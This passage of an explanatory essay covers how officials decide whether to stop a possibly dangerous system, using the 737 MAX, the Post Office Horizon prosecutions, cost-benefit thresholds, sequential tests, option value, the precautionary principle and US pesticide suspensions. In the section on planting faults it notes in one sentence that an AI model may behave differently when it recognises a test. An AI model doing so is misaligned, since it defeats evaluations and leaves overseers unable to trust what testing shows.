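The FAA had better reasons to wait than its statement conveyed. Nobody had yet read the Ethiopian flight's recorders. Pilots, weather, maintenance and sabotage also bring down aircraft, and two crashes shortly after take-off need not have the same cause. The agency had also spent the winter checking its response to the first crash, running simulator sessions to test the new procedure and reviewing how mechanics calibrated the sensors. It had a precedent for waiting, having grounded the 787 only after a second battery fire, according to Insurance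 Journal's *FAA Signals Confidence in Airworthiness of Boeing 737 MAX*.

Officials who wait for data also avoid grounding an aircraft every time the public is frightened. The FAA looked for data and acted within hours of finding a "potential" link, without waiting for proof.

This is a better defence of the three-day delay than of the decision to keep the planes flying from November to March. No 737 MAX crashed between March 10 and March 13, and if the specialists needed two days with the satellite data, waiting for them added little risk. The earlier decision was the harmful one, and it rested on the assumption that pilots would manage. The simulator sessions had not exposed the weakness in that assumption. The FAA later concluded from the flight recorders that neither crew had been able to manage the moving stabiliser and the many other effects of one failed sensor.

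### Horizon and the 76 branches

A search that found nothing did more lasting harm at the British Post Office. Most of its branches are run by subpostmasters, who are responsible for the money in their branch although they are not employees. From 1999 they had to do their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it could prosecute without going through the police. Courts convicted hundreds of people of theft, fraud or false accounting.

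In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, published an interim report saying it had so far found no evidence of system-wide, or systemic, problems with the Horizon software. The report also mentioned two incidents in which defects in Horizon had produced wrong balances or transactions at 76 branches. In public, the Post Office stressed the finding about systemic problems.

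Seventy-six branches were fewer than 1 percent of a network of more than 11,000, so the defects were not widespread. But a court trying a subpostmaster needs to know how often a bug is the cause of an otherwise unexplained shortfall. The share of all branches affected is little help with that, because prosecutors see only the branches with shortfalls, and bugs that are rare across the network can be common among those. Suppose that 100 subpostmasters had stolen money in the period when bugs created false shortfalls at 76 branches. Bugs would then have caused 76 of the 176 shortfalls, or 43 percent.

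The Post Office also had a warning in its own statistics that an individual subpostmaster could not see. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that there were an average of six convictions of subpostmasters and staff a year before Horizon, and that the prosecution rate then rose by 766 percent. The rise was a reason to suspect Horizon, the one thing that had changed in every branch. It did not prove that Horizon was faulty, because better accounting could have exposed thefts that used to go unnoticed.

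In December 2019 the High Court ruled in a case brought by a large group of subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and that they had done so many times. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* contrasts the first finding with the Post Office's years of prosecutions. Fraser did not need to show that Horizon usually made errors. It handled most transactions correctly and was still too unreliable to convict someone on.

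### The presumption that computers work

A change in English criminal law made such faults harder to expose. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could use a computer's output as evidence only if they showed that the computer had been working properly or that any malfunction had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which proposes reforms of English law. The Post Office had supported the change, calling the old requirement "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

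Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if someone shows that the software may not have been working, whoever relies on its output must prove that it was. In the terms used for the pumps, the defendant has a burden of production, and the prosecutor then has the burden of persuasion.

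That burden is heavier than it sounds. Green (2023) points out in *Computer says guilty* that a presumption causes injustice if rebutting it is unrealistic, and a subpostmaster had no access to Fujitsu's code or error records. Such a defendant had almost no chance of finding a bug if there was one. By the formula for an empty search, the defendant's failure to produce evidence of a bug should therefore have left the court's suspicion of Horizon almost unchanged. The presumption instead allowed the court to treat that failure as enough to conclude that Horizon had worked correctly.

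Writers disagree about how much the presumption that computers are reliable contributed to the Post Office scandal. Bentham's Gaze states that the Post Office relied on it in its prosecutions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Both could be right, because lawyers rarely cite a presumption that nobody is challenging. If so, repealing it would not be enough unless defendants also got access to the system.

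The government's main argument for keeping the presumption has been that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, and proving that every device worked could delay trials for rape, fraud and driving offences. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, asked how computer evidence can remain above the law if it is so common, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Most of that evidence consists of messages and photographs that a device merely stores, so a compromise is possible. The government's 2025 call for evidence suggested limiting reform to material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

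Reform has been slow. The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew that amendment, and in March she withdrew a milder one that would have admitted disputed computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had believed after meeting the minister that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He also told the March debate that, according to the minister, France, Germany and India all demand more proof that digital evidence is reliable.

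The committee that writes those rules included a related item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer in its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). But the amendments it signed in June, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), leave the part on hearsay unchanged. Most of the amendments took effect on October 5, and the presumption still appears to be in force.

### What an informative statement reports

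Readers can judge a no-evidence statement only if the investigators describe their search. The investigators need to say which fault they looked for, and how rare it could be and still be dangerous. They should list what they examined and what they could not examine, and say whether the operator chose the data. Most importantly, they should estimate the chance that their search would have found the fault if it existed, and explain where the estimate comes from.

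One way to measure detection probability is to plant faults. The pump company could put 20 known faults into copies of its software and give them to reviewers without saying where the faults are. If the reviewers find 18, their detection probability for faults of that kind is about 90 percent, and a search of the real software that found nothing would cut the chance of a fault from 60 percent to 13 percent. But with only 20 planted faults, the true detection probability could easily be 70 percent, which would leave a 31 percent chance. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, and the method fails if a system behaves differently under test, as an AI model may when it recognises a test.

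Officials often have no time to measure anything, as in the two days after the Ethiopian crash, but they can still say what they know and when they will know more. On March 12 Elwell could have told the public that every 737 MAX had a known flaw, that pilots had instructions for dealing with it, and that the FAA could not yet tell whether the flaw had also caused the new crash. He could have added that specialists were comparing satellite data from the two crashes and expected a result within a day or so. All of this was true, and it would have let airlines and passengers decide for themselves whether to fly.

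## How much suspicion is enough to stop

Even a careful search for a fault gives the decision-maker only a probability that one exists. If engineers test the infusion pumps thoroughly and find nothing, the chance of a dangerous fault might fall from 60 to 13 percent. The decision-maker must still decide whether 13 percent is low enough to leave the pumps running.

### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *H* the harm that stopping it now would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping, which people bear whether or not the danger is real. On average, stopping avoids *pH* of harm and costs *C*, so it is the better choice when

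*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

If a pause costs $200 million and would avoid $20 billion of harm, the threshold is 1 percent. A hundred pauses at that level of suspicion would cost $20 billion altogether. About 99 would turn out to be unnecessary, and the other would avoid $20 billion of harm.

In the pump case, stopping for six weeks would lead to four deaths, and continuing with faulty software would lead to 20, so the threshold for stopping is a 4/20, or 20 percent, probability that the software is faulty. The pumps should stop if that probability is 60 percent, but they can run if it is 13 percent, because running them would then lead to 2.6 deaths on average, fewer than the four from stopping.

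Doctors use a version of the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, puts the threshold at *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *C* is the loss from treating a healthy person and *B* the loss from failing to treat a sick one. This matches the threshold of *C*/*H* for stopping a system, because wrongly leaving a dangerous system in use causes harm *H* but avoids the loss from stopping, *C*, so *B* is *H* − *C*.

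In Kohn's version, "more likely than not" is the right standard if the two mistakes are equally bad, because *B* then equals *C* and the threshold is 50 percent. This is reasonable in a lawsuit over money, where a wrong verdict either way costs the losing party about the same. For a suspected product, a 50 percent threshold means that *H* is exactly twice *C*. A regulator who needs 75 percent certainty before stopping a product is acting as if the harm were only a third larger than the cost of stopping. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) make the same complaint about the 5 percent significance level common in science, which stays fixed however bad each kind of error is.

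*H* includes only the harm that this stop would prevent. If officials could stop the system next week and still prevent nearly all of the damage, *H* for this week's decision is one week's harm. For a space shuttle about to launch, *H* is the whole loss.

The rule does not always favour stopping, even when lives are at stake. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's figures implied about a 1 percent chance of another by April 2019. If a crash kills 157 people and each death is valued at a round $10 million, *H* is about $1.6 billion and grounding the fleet was worth about $16 million. Spread over 300 aircraft and five months, that is about $350 a day for each aircraft, far less than an idle airliner costs. On those figures the FAA was right to keep the aircraft flying, but its 1 percent estimate was wrong.

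### Pausing to find out

The calculation so far counts only the harm that a stop avoids. A short pause can also show whether there is any danger, so it can be worthwhile on much weaker suspicion.

Suppose the engineers can test the pumps only by taking them all off the wards for three days, which would lead to about 0.3 deaths. The test would detect a fault 90 percent of the time. If it finds one, the pumps stay off for the rest of the six weeks, and otherwise they go back into use. At a 60 percent chance of a fault, this plan leads to 3.4 deaths on average, compared with four if the pumps stay off for the full six weeks and 12 if they keep running.

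The pause is better than running the pumps when the chance of a fault is above about 2 percent, a tenth of the earlier 20 percent threshold. Above about 71 percent, testing cannot change the decision, because the chance of a fault would still be above 20 percent even if the test found nothing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the same two kinds of threshold for doctors, who should test a patient only when the probability of disease is between them.

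If the test could not detect anything, the threshold for the three-day pause would go back up to 20 percent. Officials who want to pause on slight suspicion should therefore be able to name the test they will run and the result that would end the pause.

Anyone who stops a system to get information should also explain why getting it requires a stop. At Davis-Besse it did, since nobody could inspect the nozzles while the reactor ran. The need for a stop is less clear for the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations. Every clotting case that doctors confirmed during the pause came from a dose given earlier, so most of the reports would probably have arrived anyway. When engineers can learn just as much from a running system, the need for information is a reason to investigate but not to stop, and a pause has to pass the ordinary *C*/*H* test. A pause may still speed up the investigation, because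 a company that is losing sales has a reason to hurry.

### Boundaries fixed in advance

Evidence about a suspected system usually arrives gradually, and someone has to decide when there is enough. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) sets out a rule for making that decision. The investigator chooses acceptable risks for the two possible mistakes, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough for one decision or the other.

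Suppose inspectors check the pumps' doses one by one. Nurses' errors make one dose in 1,000 wrong when the software is sound, and three in 1,000 are wrong when it is faulty. The inspectors keep a running ratio, starting at 1, that compares how likely their results would be with faulty software and with sound software. Each wrong dose triples the ratio, and each correct dose multiplies it by about 0.998.

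Let α be the accepted risk of stopping sound pumps and β the accepted risk of clearing faulty ones. Wald's boundaries are approximately

stop if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α; clear the pumps if it falls to β/(1 − α)

With α at 5 percent and β at 1 percent, the pumps stop when the ratio reaches about 20, and the inspectors clear them when it falls to about 1/95. Stopping them takes three wrong doses in quick succession, and clearing them takes about 2,300 correct doses in a row. With the two risks swapped, stopping them would take five wrong doses in quick succession, and clearing them would take about 1,500 correct doses in a row.

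A sequential test can expose a pattern that nobody notices case by case. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that the method could have helped to identify Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, well before the authorities did. But it determines only when there is enough evidence to decide, so a default rule is still needed to settle whether the pumps run while the inspectors are counting.

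Clinical trials use similar boundaries. A data monitoring committee, a group of experts independent of the company, reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that the committee agree on its procedures before it sees any interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols.

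Frequent checking produces false alarms. If a treatment has no effect and a committee tests the data five times at equal intervals, accepting a 5 percent risk of error each time, its overall risk of a false alarm is about 14 percent. People who have already seen the results may also adjust the rule to fit the answer they want. NASA's managers did something like this when they declined to call the October 2002 foam strike an anomaly.

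The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. A patient in a trial loses little if a useless drug is withdrawn too early, but may die if a harmful one continues. The agency makes an exception when the drug also seems to be working, since the committee may then need a more precise estimate of the harm. A drug that works raises *C* in the threshold. The committee can also recommend a lower dose or exclude the patients most at risk, which may avoid much of the harm while losing less than stopping the trial would.

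FDA guidance from 2006 describes stopping boundaries as guidelines that a committee can depart from, for example when a drug has crossed the boundary for benefit but new safety concerns have appeared.

*Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* (Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues, 2016) reports that trial plans often leave the stopping guidelines vague or omit them. The plan for FEAST, a trial in Africa that gave critically ill children rapid infusions of fluid, had no explicit stopping rules. As *When enough is enough* recounts, it required "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that one treatment was better than another to stop. The committee eventually stopped the trial because more children were dying with the rapid infusions than without them. Such a strict standard protects the credibility of the result, which matters if doctors everywhere already use the treatment, but it exposes more children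 in the trial to harm while the proof accumulates.

A regulator could set such boundaries for a product in use by announcing at approval how many overdoses per million doses would trigger a pause. Its job would be harder than a trial committee's, because there is often no comparison group to show what would have happened without the drug. The company also usually sees the data first, whereas a trial committee sees data that the company does not.

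### When a step cannot be undone

If one choice is permanent and the other is not, a decision-maker who expects to learn more has an extra reason to avoid the permanent one. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for decisions about developing natural land, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

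Suppose a government can clear a forest this year or next. From next year on, the cleared land would be worth $10 million. The forest would be worth either $18 million or nothing, with equal chances, and the government will find out which at the start of next year. If the government waits, it can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not, which is worth (18 + 10)/2 = $14 million on average. That is $4 million more than the cleared land is worth, and this difference is the value of the option to wait. Clearing the forest now makes sense only if an extra year of cleared land is worth more than $4 million, even though the forest's average value is only $9 million.

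In general, if *K* is the later value of keeping the forest and *D* that of developing the land, the option value is

E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*])

where E means the average over what the government might learn. This is never negative, since choosing after the facts are known cannot be worse on average than choosing before. But Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the option has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

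When continued use could do permanent damage, option value favours stopping. Operators can restart a shut-down reactor after an inspection, but they can't undo a meltdown. However, some stops are also permanent, such as when a hospital sells the only machines that could deliver a withdrawn treatment.

Suppose that closing an old chemical plant for good would cost $200 million, and that the plant would do $1 billion of harm over its remaining life if it is dangerous. The threshold is then 20 percent, so if the chance of danger is 30 percent, the plant should close under the simple rule. But suppose an inspection next month would show for certain whether the plant is dangerous, and a dangerous plant would do $10 million of harm in the meantime. Waiting for the inspection, and closing the plant only if it is found to be dangerous, would cost 0.3 × (10 + 200) = $63 million on average, less than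 a third of the cost of closing it now.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analyses both effects together. Permanent damage is a reason to act early, and the costs that a policy commits people to are a reason to wait. In his basic model, the harm from a unit of pollution rises and falls unpredictably, and a government can pay a fixed, unrecoverable sum to end emissions. If the harm has no trend and varies by about 20 percent a year, and the interest rate is 4 percent, the government should wait until the harm is twice the level at which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify acting. The economist Sims notes that in environmental policy the reason to wait is often stronger.

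That finding does not apply directly to an emergency withdrawal, because a new power station filter commits its owner to decades of cost, while a two-week suspension mostly means losing two weeks of use. Option value is therefore a reason to choose the stop that is easiest to reverse. A regulator unsure about the pumps should suspend them before revoking the licence, and a company should keep the withdrawn software in case it turns out to be sound. Few stops are perfectly reversible, as the damage to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's reputation showed. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time moves only forward, so what matters is the cost of restoring the earlier position.

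### Guessed numbers

Critics of the threshold can fairly say that *p* and *H* are often guesses, and that dividing one by the other only makes the result look more precise than it is.

The decision often does not require precise numbers. If the threshold is 1 percent, someone who puts the chance of danger at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent should both want to stop. Even the lowest estimate of deaths from phenformin supported Califano's decision to suspend the drug, unless losing it would kill about as many patients. When plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the disagreement matters, and a short pause to learn more is most likely to be worthwhile. Refusing to estimate does not avoid the problem, because any fixed standard of proof implies some ratio of *H* to *C*.

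A more serious problem is that official estimates can be wrong in the same direction. At Davis-Besse, the NRC put the added risk of core damage over seven weeks at 1 in 200,000. At that risk, an early shutdown costing even $10 million would have been worthwhile only if core damage would do more than $2 trillion of harm. But the estimate left out corrosion. When an estimated probability is very small, the chance that the analysis is wrong can matter more than its result. If there was a 1 in 100 chance that the NRC's calculation had missed something important, and a 1 in 100 chance of core damage if it had, the total risk was at least 1 in 10,000, or 20 times the official figure.

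When *C* and *H* are guesses, an operator can exaggerate *C* and a rival can exaggerate *H*. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence. A regulator can limit this by estimating both figures at approval, before anyone knows whether they will favor stopping or continuing.

### Very large harms

If *H* is large enough, the rule seems to require stopping almost everything. Suppose a critic claims that a system could cause $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If a pause costs $200 million, the threshold is 2 in a million, and nobody can show that a complicated system's chance of causing disaster is lower than that.

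*H* is only the harm this stop would avoid, which may be much less than the harm the critic fears. If rivals run similar systems, pausing one of them for two weeks might prevent only 1 percent of the expected damage. *H* is then $1 trillion, and the threshold rises a hundredfold, to 0.02 percent.

Stopping a system can also lead to unlikely disasters. A suspended drug might have controlled the next epidemic, and a closed power station might have kept hospitals running in a war. Someone who counts every imaginable disaster from running a system must also count those from stopping it, and without evidence there is little reason to think one set outweighs the other. Evidence about the particular system, such as an overdose or a cracked nozzle, provides that reason.

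A regulator could therefore require some specific evidence before any stop, however large the alleged harm, much as the NRC needs "adequate evidence" for an immediate order. But if the regulator required at least a 0.1 percent chance of danger and the harm really were $100 trillion, officials would sometimes accept almost $100 billion of expected harm to save $200 million. The argument for a minimum is that people are bad at telling a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion one, so a rule that depends on the difference would mostly reward whoever tells the most frightening story.

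A low threshold can still make sense when the evidence is good, and the NRC's limits on added risk at reactors are far below 1 percent. Kaivanto and Kwon treat the precautionary principle as the limiting case, in which failing to intervene is so much worse than intervening needlessly that intervening is always best.

### False alarms

With a threshold of 1 percent, most stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and people who have lived through several may ignore the next. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith calculate how this affects the threshold. They estimate that Aesop's villagers lost about $60 of work each time they ran to the hill and stood to lose $600 of sheep, so the boy should have called them once the chance of a wolf reached 10 percent, even though up to 90 percent of such calls would be false alarms.

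Their model then allows for people who ignore warnings. If a fixed share of people ignore every warning, the best threshold for issuing one does not change. It rises only if false alarms make people less willing to respond. In one version, all probabilities of danger are equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so 60 percent respond if warnings are issued only when danger is at least 60 percent likely. The best threshold is then about 58 percent, even if responding costs almost nothing. In another case, with a cost-loss ratio of 1 percent and people only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold rises from 1 percent to about 30 percent.

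These results depend on a relationship that Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. They also apply better to weather warnings than to withdrawals, because a regulator can switch off the pumps without convincing each nurse. Where trust matters, as with a vaccine, *C* should include the expected loss of trust. If that loss adds $100 million to the pause's $200 million cost, the threshold rises from 1 to 1.5 percent. After the Johnson & Johnson pause, people seem to have lost trust mostly in the paused vaccine.

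### Unequal blame

The officials who apply the threshold also consider their own careers. An official who fears blame for a needless stop three times as much as blame for a disaster acts as if *C* were three times as large. In the pump case, that raises the threshold from 20 to 60 percent, which is high enough that the pumps keep running.

The bias could favor either continuing or stopping. An official who orders a needless stop can be identified and faces an angry operator, whereas the harm from continuing may never happen, and many people share the blame if it does. The NRC staff's fear of lawsuits over Davis-Besse fits this pattern. But after a widely reported death, the easiest course may be to stop everything similar. Gollier and Treich warn that politicians can misuse precaution for demagogy or to protect domestic industries. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*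 finds, in a theoretical model, that an elected decision-maker would take precautions less often than is best for society, but it does not measure how officials behave.

A threshold published in advance would help with both biases. An official who stops the pumps at an estimated 25 percent could cite the 20 percent rule if the software turns out to be sound, and one who leaves them running at 13 percent could do the same after a death. This defence works only if the official records the estimate before anyone knows how the case ends.

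## Precautionary rules and the duty to prove safety

People who want officials to act sooner against products suspected of being dangerous often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that protective action should not have to wait for proof of danger. They may mean one or both of two reforms. The first lowers the standard of proof, so that the regulator can act on weaker evidence. The second reverses the burden of persuasion, so that the operator must show that its product is safe enough to stay in use.

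Lowering the standard of proof and reversing the burden can lead to the same decision as long as someone can estimate the chance of danger, because a burden and a standard together set a single threshold. The choice between them matters when nobody can make an estimate, for example because a drug pump company has not released its logs. The pumps then keep running if the regulator bears the burden, however low the standard, and stop if the company bears it. But if a law only reversed the burden, anyone could stop a product just by questioning it. The law therefore also needs a trigger, which is some evidence that the regulator must produce before the company has to prove safety. Three overdoses soon after a software update might be enough.

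### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The best-known version of the precautionary principle lowers the standard of proof but does not shift the burden. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) bars governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government could not demand "absolute proof", as the NRC's Inspector General accused the agency of doing at Davis-Besse, but one that insisted on 95 percent certainty could still claim to comply.

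In 1998 a group of academics and environmental campaigners asked for both reforms in SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*. It calls for precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Howard's commentary on the statement, *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, lists these as separate tenets. The statement sets no standard of proof for the proponent, and unlike the Rio text, it does not require the threatened harm to be serious.

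In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and change as new data arrive. It was willing to shift the burden of proof in some cases but not in general. edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use* reports that this angered environmental groups, who wanted producers to bear the burden by default, while the American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the document.

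Official descriptions of the Commission's policy disagree about which burden can shift. In its press release, the European Commission (2000) referred to responsibility for "producing the scientific evidence" needed for a full risk assessment, which is a burden of production. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, a producer may have to "prove the absence of danger", which is a very heavy burden of persuasion. A company that supplied good but inconclusive data could meet the first burden and still fail the second.

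European food law made the lower standard binding two years later. Under Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, authorities may take provisional measures when an assessment of the available information has identified possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must restrict trade no more than necessary, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time while they wait for better information. Article 7 does not require the producer to prove anything. Under *Fidenato*, a government cannot use it to avoid the stricter test for authorised genetically modified crops.

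The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), reports that most experts do not think the precautionary principle itself requires a ban or a reversed burden of proof. The criticism that precaution demands proof of safety therefore applies only to some versions of the principle.

### How much evidence *Pfizer* required

In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related human medicines would stop working. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health.

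In *Pfizer* (case T-13/99), the Court upheld the ban in 2002. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the judges rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the claim that the authorities had misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court held that a risk assessment does not have to provide "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk". But authorities may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" that rests on unverified conjecture. They must first assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

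*Pfizer* changed the standard of proof much more than the burden. EU institutions still had to produce a proper assessment with enough scientific support for the suspected risk, but they did not have to show that resistance had already harmed patients. They could depart from their committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of similar quality. The Court also accepted that nobody can prove a complete absence of risk.

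In the pump case, three overdoses after an update are more than conjecture, but a rival's remark that any software might fail is only conjecture. Many real suspicions fall between these, and the Court set no numerical threshold. Its rule does require a minimum of specific evidence when the alleged harm is very large.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution. Using the infusion pumps could harm patients, but so could taking them off the wards, and restoring the earlier software could bring back old defects. A regulator who had to prove an option safe before choosing it could therefore choose none of them.

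Sunstein points out that strict drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but delays good ones, and that a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. He thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They tend to notice new and vivid dangers and forget what they would lose by giving up a product. Sunstein accepts the mild Rio version of the principle and supports special precautions against catastrophes.

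Stephen Gardiner replies in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the strong principle to cases where it makes sense. He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and lists the conditions for using it:

- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome they can guarantee;
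- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities.

A food colouring suspected of causing cancer could meet all four conditions, since people lose very little if sweets are a different colour. The pumps do not, because patients may die whichever way the regulator decides. Gardiner's version avoids Sunstein's paradox but does not apply in many emergencies, where stopping is also dangerous.

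Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) treats the principle as a family of rules, each specifying how much evidence of how much harm justifies which precaution. Steel also requires consistency, meaning that a rule may not recommend a precaution that the same rule would forbid. If several precautions meet this requirement, the decision-maker should choose the least costly.

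A rule against anything that could credibly kill a patient cannot justify withdrawing all the pumps for six weeks, because the withdrawal would lead to about four deaths. If the threshold is instead ten deaths, the rule forbids running faulty pumps, which would lead to 20 deaths, and allows the withdrawal. The regulator should then check whether a less disruptive measure would also work, such as barring the pumps from use with drugs that can kill in overdose.

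Steel's answer rebuts the charge of paralysis, but it gives the decision-maker a lot of freedom to choose the level of harm. A regulator who wanted the pumps to keep running could set the level at 25 deaths. The *C*/*H* threshold leaves less room for this but requires a probability estimate that may not exist.

A different objection, from industry, applies directly to a reversed burden. *The Precautionary Principle* (Hathcock, 2000), written for a trade association of food-supplement makers, calls proof of safety an "impossible demand". That is right if safety means no risk at all. But a legislature can ask for less, such as 80 percent confidence that the pumps are sound, or a showing that a product's benefits outweigh its risks, which is the standard in American pesticide law.

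### Pesticide law in the United States

A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and must show that it "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The EPA includes risks to human health and weighs the risks against the benefits to farmers. Medicines and aircraft also need prior approval, but for pesticides the burden of proof never moves to the regulator. It rests "at all times" on whoever wants the registration to begin or continue, according to an EPA order in the Federal Register (2024).

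To cancel a pesticide's registration, the EPA must present a case at the hearing, and the company must then persuade the judge that the registration should stand. The rules in the eCFR place the "ultimate burden of persuasion" on the proponent of the registration. If the evidence is even, the pesticide should lose its registration, whereas under the general rule in *Greenwich Collieries* the agency would lose.

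Getting to that decision takes a long time. The U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* sets out the steps for cancelling a pesticide:

1. The EPA sends the Secretary of Agriculture its proposal, with an analysis of the effects on farming and food prices, at least 60 days before it notifies the company. It also consults a scientific panel.
2. It notifies the company and publishes its reasons. The cancellation takes effect after 30 days unless the company corrects the problem or someone affected asks for a hearing.
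3. If there is a hearing, the judge can refer scientific questions to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which has 60 days to report.
4. The EPA issues its final order within 90 days of the end of the hearing.

In a recent case the EPA assumed that the hearing alone would take at least 18 months. Farmers can use the pesticide during that time unless the EPA suspends it. The company eventually has to prove that the pesticide is safe, but a default-to-continue rule applies until then.

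The EPA can suspend a pesticide during cancellation proceedings to prevent an "imminent hazard". The company first has five days to request a hearing, which must normally start within another five. The presiding officer has ten days after the evidence closes to make a recommendation, and the head of the agency has seven more to decide. In an emergency, the EPA can suspend the pesticide first and hold this hearing afterwards. An emergency order expires after 90 days if the agency has not begun to cancel the registration. A company can challenge the order in court at once, but the order stays in force unless the judge decides otherwise.

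These faster procedures require more evidence of danger. To suspend a product, the EPA must find that serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two that cancellation would take, which is the test Judge Corcoran borrowed in the phenformin case. To issue an emergency order, the EPA must expect such harm within the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. The company again bears the burden of persuasion at the suspension hearing, under a separate section of the eCFR, but the agency needs a defensible finding of urgent danger before the hearing can take place.

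In October 1986, the EPA issued an emergency suspension of dinoseb, a weedkiller that early studies had linked to sterility and birth defects. Farmers and food processors sued, and in *Love v. Thomas* (1988) a federal appeals court found the order arbitrary. Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the agency had relied on incomplete data about alternatives and costs, so it could not do "even a rough and ready balancing" of risks and benefits. The company has to justify its pesticide at a hearing, but the agency must work out what farmers would lose before it can order an emergency suspension.

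### The suspension of Dacthal

The EPA did not use this emergency power again until August 6, 2024, when it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal. Farmers used it mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. AMVAC Chemical Corporation was the only maker. The dates below come from the order and the EPA's announcements of the suspension in August (EPA, 2024) and the final cancellation in October (EPA, 2024).

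| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | The EPA reports signs that DCPA affects the thyroid gland in rats |
| 2013 | The EPA orders AMVAC to submit more than 20 studies, including one on the thyroid in adults and their young |
| January 2016 | The thyroid study is due |
| April 2022 | The EPA gives notice that it will suspend the DCPA used to make the final products, because data are missing |
| August 2022 | AMVAC submits the thyroid study |
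| May 2023 | The EPA publishes its assessment of the risks to people |
| April 2024 | The EPA warns the public, and AMVAC says it has stopped selling Dacthal |
| August 2024 | The EPA issues the emergency order |
| October 2024 | The EPA cancels the remaining registrations at AMVAC's request |

The thyroid study arrived more than six and a half years late. It found that rat fetuses had disturbed thyroid hormones when their mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day. A dose ten times as high did not affect the mothers' own thyroids. The EPA estimated that people handling the product could receive up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In a human fetus, such hormone changes can lead to low birth weight and lasting brain damage. The label required workers to stay out of treated fields for 12 hours, but the EPA found that the fields remained unsafe for 25 days or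 more for many crops and tasks.

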